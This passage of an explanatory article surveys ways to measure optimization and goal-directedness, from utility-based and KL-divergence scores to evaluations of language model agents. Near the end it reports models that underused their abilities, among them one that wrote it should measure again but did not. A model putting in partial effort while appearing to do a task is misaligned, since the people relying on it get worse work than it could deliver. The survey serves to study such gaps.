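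Ordinary entropy depends on a probability distribution, so it needs a set of possible starting states. Daniel C prefers algorithmic entropy, which in the simplest case is the Kolmogorov complexity of a coarse description of a single state. With it, we could compare the first and last states of one run without averaging over any others. Algorithmic entropy has the same drawbacks as Altair's proposal to use complexity, though Daniel C cites an argument that the choice of programming language makes little difference for realistic computers.

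## Scoring the difference when the goal is uncertain

Even if everyone agrees on how likely each outcome would have been without the controller, which partly depends on what people believe, the score also depends on how we turn the difference between two sets of probabilities into a number. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank two controllers differently. We also need to know which outcomes the controller was aiming for, and we may not be able to infer that from its behaviour.

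### Six conditions and what they leave

Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel took up the first problem in 2023, in a follow-up to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. They compare the default distribution with the distribution of outcomes that the controller brings about, using a utility function. They wanted a measure that meets six conditions:

- **Continuity:** small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes to the score.
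- **Scaling:** multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
- **Translation:** adding the same number to every utility doesn't change it either.
- **Zero:** the score is 0 if expected utility is the same as by default.
- **Monotonicity:** higher expected utility always gets a higher score.
- **Linearity:** a controller that behaves like A half the time and like B the other half scores the average of A and B, and likewise for other proportions.

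Scaling and translation matter because the units and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary, like those of a thermometer. Altair earlier suggested dividing the gain in expected utility by its starting level, but that score changes under translation. A rise from 20 to 30 scores 0.5, but if we add 100 to every utility, the same rise scores 0.08. Linearity lets us score each outcome separately and then average, as information theory does with messages.

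There was also an informal seventh condition. The measure should be interesting, meaning that it should tell us something we couldn't easily learn from expected utility itself. But MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that the first six conditions allow only measures of this form:

score = (expected utility with the controller − expected utility by default) ÷ scale

The scale is a positive number, such as the gap between the best and worst utilities. It can depend on the default distribution and the utility function, but not on what the controller does. The proof has three steps:

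1. Any distribution is a mixture of certain outcomes. By linearity, the score is therefore an average of numbers attached to the individual outcomes.
2. Those numbers work like a utility function, and by monotonicity they rank every distribution in the same order as the original utilities. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern says that two utility functions can do this only if one is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.
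3. The default itself has to score 0, which fixes the constant and leaves only the multiplier free.

Strictly, we also have to exclude anyone who is indifferent between all outcomes. The scaling condition keeps a person's score the same as we shrink their utilities towards zero. At zero, every outcome is equally good and the score has to be 0, so continuity would make every score 0.

Measuring in bits doesn't necessarily avoid this result. John Wentworth showed that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the average length of a coded message about the outcome, if the code gives shorter descriptions to better outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that using this length to measure optimization makes one action's advantage over another in bits equal to its advantage in expected utility, so doubling the utilities doubles the number of bits.

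### When the worse gamble scores more

Yudkowsky's formula satisfies scaling, translation and linearity but not the other three conditions. In a counterexample from the 2023 follow-up, three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One controller always gets the outcome worth 3, while another has an even chance of getting the one worth 0 or the one worth 4.

The outcome worth 3 scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, because two of the three outcomes are at least as good. The outcome worth 4 scores 1.58 bits and the outcome worth 0 scores 0, so the gamble between them averages 0.79 bits.

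| What happens | Expected utility | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 0.58 bits |
| The default | 2.33 | 0.72 bits |
| Even chance of 0 or 4 | 2 | 0.79 bits |

The scores put all three rows in the opposite order from expected utility. Going from a utility of 3 to 4 adds a whole bit, while going from 0 to 3 adds only 0.58 bits. The formula is also discontinuous. If we raise the utility of the worst outcome from 0 towards 3, the score for getting the 3 stays at 0.58 bits until the two utilities are equal, then drops to zero.

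A reader of the follow-up asked why anyone would want the zero and monotonicity conditions. For someone who cares only about income, the reader argued, an armed robbery could take more optimization power than a menial job even if it paid less. The reply was that this is reasonable for a measure of how difficult an outcome is to achieve, but the conditions suit a measure that counts only useful optimization. Yudkowsky's formula doesn't quite measure difficulty either, because it counts every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one achieved. If the robbery paid less than most of the alternatives, it would score close to zero however hard it was.

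### The least change that does as well

Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up linearity instead. We first choose a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, regardless of which is better. The score is the smallest departure from the default that would give at least as much expected utility as the controller did. A controller that changes the world a lot for a small benefit gets credit only for the small change that would have been enough to produce that benefit.

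MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measured the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a default p and an alternative q is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x) ÷ q(x))

The measure is zero if p and q are the same. For controllers that do worse than the default, the measure subtracts the smallest departure that would bring expected utility back to the default level.

The controller that always gets the 3 has an expected utility of 3. The smallest shift in the default probabilities that gives the same expected utility is from one third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The controller scores 0.14 bits and the gamble scores −0.02 bits, so this measure ranks the controller higher, as expected utility does.

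Without linearity, a controller's score is not the average of the scores for its individual runs. A controller that always gets 0 scores −1.26 bits and one that always gets 4 scores infinity, but one that gets each half the time scores −0.02 bits. We therefore couldn't score a missile's flights one at a time and then average them.

The infinity comes from the order of p and q in the divergence. In this order, the divergence is infinite whenever the controller rules out an outcome the default allows, so a controller that always gets the best outcome scores infinity even if the default gets it 90% of the time. With D(q‖p), a guaranteed 4 would score 1.58 bits, as it does under Yudkowsky's formula. The follow-up notes that other measures of departure from the default are possible, and the choice of measure seems to matter a good deal for reliable controllers.

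### Errors in the default

High scores are hard to measure because the score rises by one bit each time the default probability of success halves. Suppose we run a system 1,000 times without its controller. If 500 runs succeed, a success with the controller scores 1 bit, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.09. If only 5 runs succeed, a success with the controller scores 7.6 bits, with an interval from 6.4 to 9.3.

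Expected utility has the opposite weakness. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, a controller that always succeeds gains 0.995 when the default succeeds 5 times in 1,000. If the default's true success rate is half that, the gain is 0.9975. An error in the rate barely changes the gain, but the gain is also nearly the same for a one-in-a-thousand achievement as for a one-in-a-million one.

### Ranking controllers and crediting them

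Often we only want to know which of two controllers is better. If both work in the same situation and we measure expected utility gained, the baseline then makes no difference:

(A's expected utility − default) − (B's expected utility − default) = A's expected utility − B's expected utility

We compare two thermostats for our heated room, with utility defined as minus the long-run distance from 20°C. The first averages a utility of −1 and the second −3.

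| Baseline | First thermostat gains | Second thermostat gains |
|---|---|---|
| Heater always off | 14 | 12 |
| One random command for the whole run | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Heater fixed at 1.5 | −1 | −3 |

The first thermostat scores 2 more than the second under every baseline, so we can choose between them without agreeing on one. But how much the first thermostat achieved depends on the baseline, and could be 14, 6.5 or −1. Comparing it with a thermostat in a warmer building also depends on the baseline, because each building has its own default.

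*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* takes the expected value of Altair's counterfactual optimization and drops the terms that don't depend on the agent. The best agent is then the one with the highest expected value at a chosen time. A ranking of outcomes isn't enough to identify that agent. Suppose one controller gets the best outcome half the time and the third best otherwise, while another usually gets the second best but occasionally the fourth. To compare them, we need to know how much better each outcome is than the next. Bagiński doubts how useful a purely ordinal idea of optimization is if we need such values anyway.

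We could use each outcome's bits from Yudkowsky's formula as its value. But then the baseline doesn't cancel, and although it can't reverse the order of two outcomes, it can reverse the order of two controllers whose outcomes vary. With equal default probabilities, the gamble on 0 or 4 scored higher than the certain 3. If the default probabilities of 0, 3 and 4 are instead 50%, 10% and 40%, the certain 3 scores 1 bit and the gamble scores 0.66.

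### A goal to fit any behaviour

All these measures are defined relative to a given goal. If we don't know the goal, we learn very little from a single run because, as Altair pointed out, we can always choose an ordering of outcomes that puts the actual one at the top.

Inferring a controller's goal from its behaviour, even over many runs, requires assuming that the controller is good at achieving that goal. A missile that hits hot engines 50 times out of 50 is presumably aiming at them, if we assume it is good at hitting its targets. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't support that assumption.

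They split an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. For every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward. Three simple explanations therefore fit any agent exactly:

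- It wants to do just what it does, and always picks the action it wants most.
- It wants to do anything except what it does, and always picks the action it wants least.
- It wants nothing, and follows a fixed rule.

More observation can't separate these three explanations, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that we already know the complete policy. They argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. A planner and a reward function together determine the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy, and these three add only a few lines to it. An account that sensibly separates what a person wants from the mistakes they make is probably more complicated. Reversing both its reward and its planner also gives another explanation of about the same complexity.

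As with Altair's use of complexity, the result depends on the programming language. In some contrived languages the sensible account would be the shortest, though Armstrong and Mindermann think no reasonable language works that way. They conclude that we have to add assumptions about rational behaviour, which we can't get from observation. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

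We usually have better evidence of a missile's or thermostat's goal than its behaviour. The manufacturer can tell us what it is for, and an engineer can find the stored target. A neural network's goal is harder to determine, because training produces the behaviour and nobody writes the goal down in a place we can read.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

We can make progress if we assume something about the planner. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) assume that an agent with a goal takes better actions more often but is otherwise as random as possible. They measure how well this assumption predicts what the agent does. Their approach follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

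For a single decision in situation s, the assumption gives each action a probability of

π_β(a | s) = exp(β × expected utility of a) ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all actions

The number β says how competent the agent is. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. For a series of decisions, a similar formula takes account of the choices still to come. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

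MEG = max over β of the expected value of Σ [log π_β(action) − log(1 ÷ number of actions)]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and the expectation is over what the agent does. The second logarithm is the baseline, which treats every action as equally likely. So the measure is how much better we predict the agent by assuming it has the goal than by assuming it acts at random.

In their main example, a mouse can go left or right and can smell which side has the cheese. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Bostock's formula also gives 0.19 nats for an 80% success rate when half the outcomes are good.

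The score doesn't change if we rescale the utilities, and it is zero for any goal the agent can't affect. However, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could put a minus sign on such a mouse's score. The score also depends on how we list the actions. If the mouse chooses by pressing buttons, adding a second "left" button that does the same thing as the first raises the perfect mouse's score from 0.69 to 0.75.

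We can estimate the measure from recorded runs, but one run isn't enough. Suppose we see a mouse make a single choice. If it goes towards the cheese, a very large β predicts this perfectly, and if it goes away, a very negative β does. The estimate is 0.69 nats either way, even for a mouse that chooses by coin toss and should score 0. With 100 choices, overfitting adds only about 0.005 nats on average.

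If we don't know the goal, we can try a class of utility functions and keep the one that best predicts the agent's behavior. We first choose which variables the utility may depend on, and the score depends on this choice. Any deterministic agent is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful. If we leave out the variable the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low.

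They show that we needn't look arbitrarily far ahead. If an agent can affect next week's state of the world only through tomorrow's, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's.

The measure was tested in a small gridworld, where an agent walks past a cliff to a goal square while wind sometimes blows it upwards. In the first experiment, the best policy was made to act at random some of the time.

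| Share of random actions | Score for the true reward | Score with an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

In the second, the policy was always optimal and the goal region grew. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 nats with one goal square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. An easy goal generally provides less evidence, because many policies achieve it. With an unknown goal, the score stayed between 32 and 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behavior seemed to fit a goal of reaching only those squares.

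An agent that is right about nine times out of ten scores only 2.4, while a perfect one scores 37.8. The reason may be that the random actions were as common beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas under the formula, mistakes that lose a lot of reward should be rare. If so, the score depends partly on whether an agent makes the right kind of mistakes, and the measure builds in an assumption about planners of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say we can't avoid. The search over unknown goals is also imperfect, since with one goal square it found a score of only 34.3, although the true reward gives 37.8.

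Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their objections seem weak. For example, they imagine a mouse in a grid without any cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. The measure gives this mouse 0, which seems right. Their objection that a goal can be described at different levels of detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in one grid fits all three. We could replace the cheese with bread, but each such test settles only one question. They also note that the calculation assumes a single agent. When two mice respond to each other, what one should do depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the number of cases grows exponentially.

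### Goals in language models

A language model's user usually states a goal in the prompt, which avoids the need to infer one. But if the model fails, we still don't know whether it couldn't do the task or didn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model with what its own abilities would allow:

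goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors of about 10%. A second task measures how well each model can estimate the height of a single block. A simulation then calculates how tall the model's towers would be if it measured that carefully every time.

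Most of the eight models scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but did not. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about them.

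The choice of baseline can affect even the ranking of models here, because each model has its own upper limit. Suppose one model builds towers of 16.3 cm when it could manage 16.6 cm, and another builds towers of 17 cm when it could manage 17.5 cm. With random towers of 15 cm as the baseline, the first model scores 0.81 and the second 0.80. With a simple strategy that averages 16 cm as the baseline, the first scores 0.50 and the second 0.67, so the second ranks higher.

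Models may also have preferences that nobody put in the prompt. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries. The choices were consistent enough for a fitted utility function to predict 94% of new ones. Zhou and Ackerman then told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Work done under a direct instruction to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognize it.

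So a utility function that fits one kind of behaviour may fail to predict another. If we scored a model's essays by the ranking its choices revealed, we would be measuring its success at something it apparently wasn't trying to do.

Another approach is to examine the model's internals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate gridworlds and trained small networks to reconstruct its internal map of each grid from its activations. On average, 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. An agent that heads confidently for the wrong square may therefore be pursuing its goal well, but with an inaccurate map.

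That figure should be compared with chance. There are only four directions, so even a map unrelated to the model would make perhaps a quarter of the wrong moves look right. In the most maze-like grids the figure was 37%, not far above that level. When a grid contained a useless key, 75% of the model's wrong moves took it closer to the key, so someone who didn't know the instructions might reasonably have concluded that the model's goal was to reach the key.

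A follow-up by some of the same researchers tries to infer the goal as well as the beliefs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, estimated how much the model valued each position from the moves it made. They then split the value lost by each move into two parts:

total loss = loss from not choosing the best move given its beliefs + loss from not knowing its position for certain

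When the model had to move without reasoning first, the first part averaged 0.467 and the second 0.214. After reasoning, the first part averaged 0.268 and the second 0.314. The model's moves then fitted its estimated beliefs better, but those beliefs were less precise. In three failures examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

However, the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing. A large first part could mean that the model acted against its own goal or the researchers inferred the wrong goal. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements alone don't identify the cause of each failure. As of September 2026, Levine still described it as a task for mathematicians to define "goal" and "belief" precisely enough to measure them in an AI system.

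*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a failing model is pursuing any goal consistently. It divides the model's errors into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. A model that gives the same wrong answer 30 times might be aiming at something else, while a model that gives many different wrong answers probably isn't aiming at anything. In every task and frontier model measured, variance made up a larger share of the error when the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

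A single wrong answer can't be divided in this way, so they usually took at least 30 samples of each. They also needed a correct answer to measure the bias from. Open-ended questions about safety had none, so for those they could measure only how much a model's answers varied.
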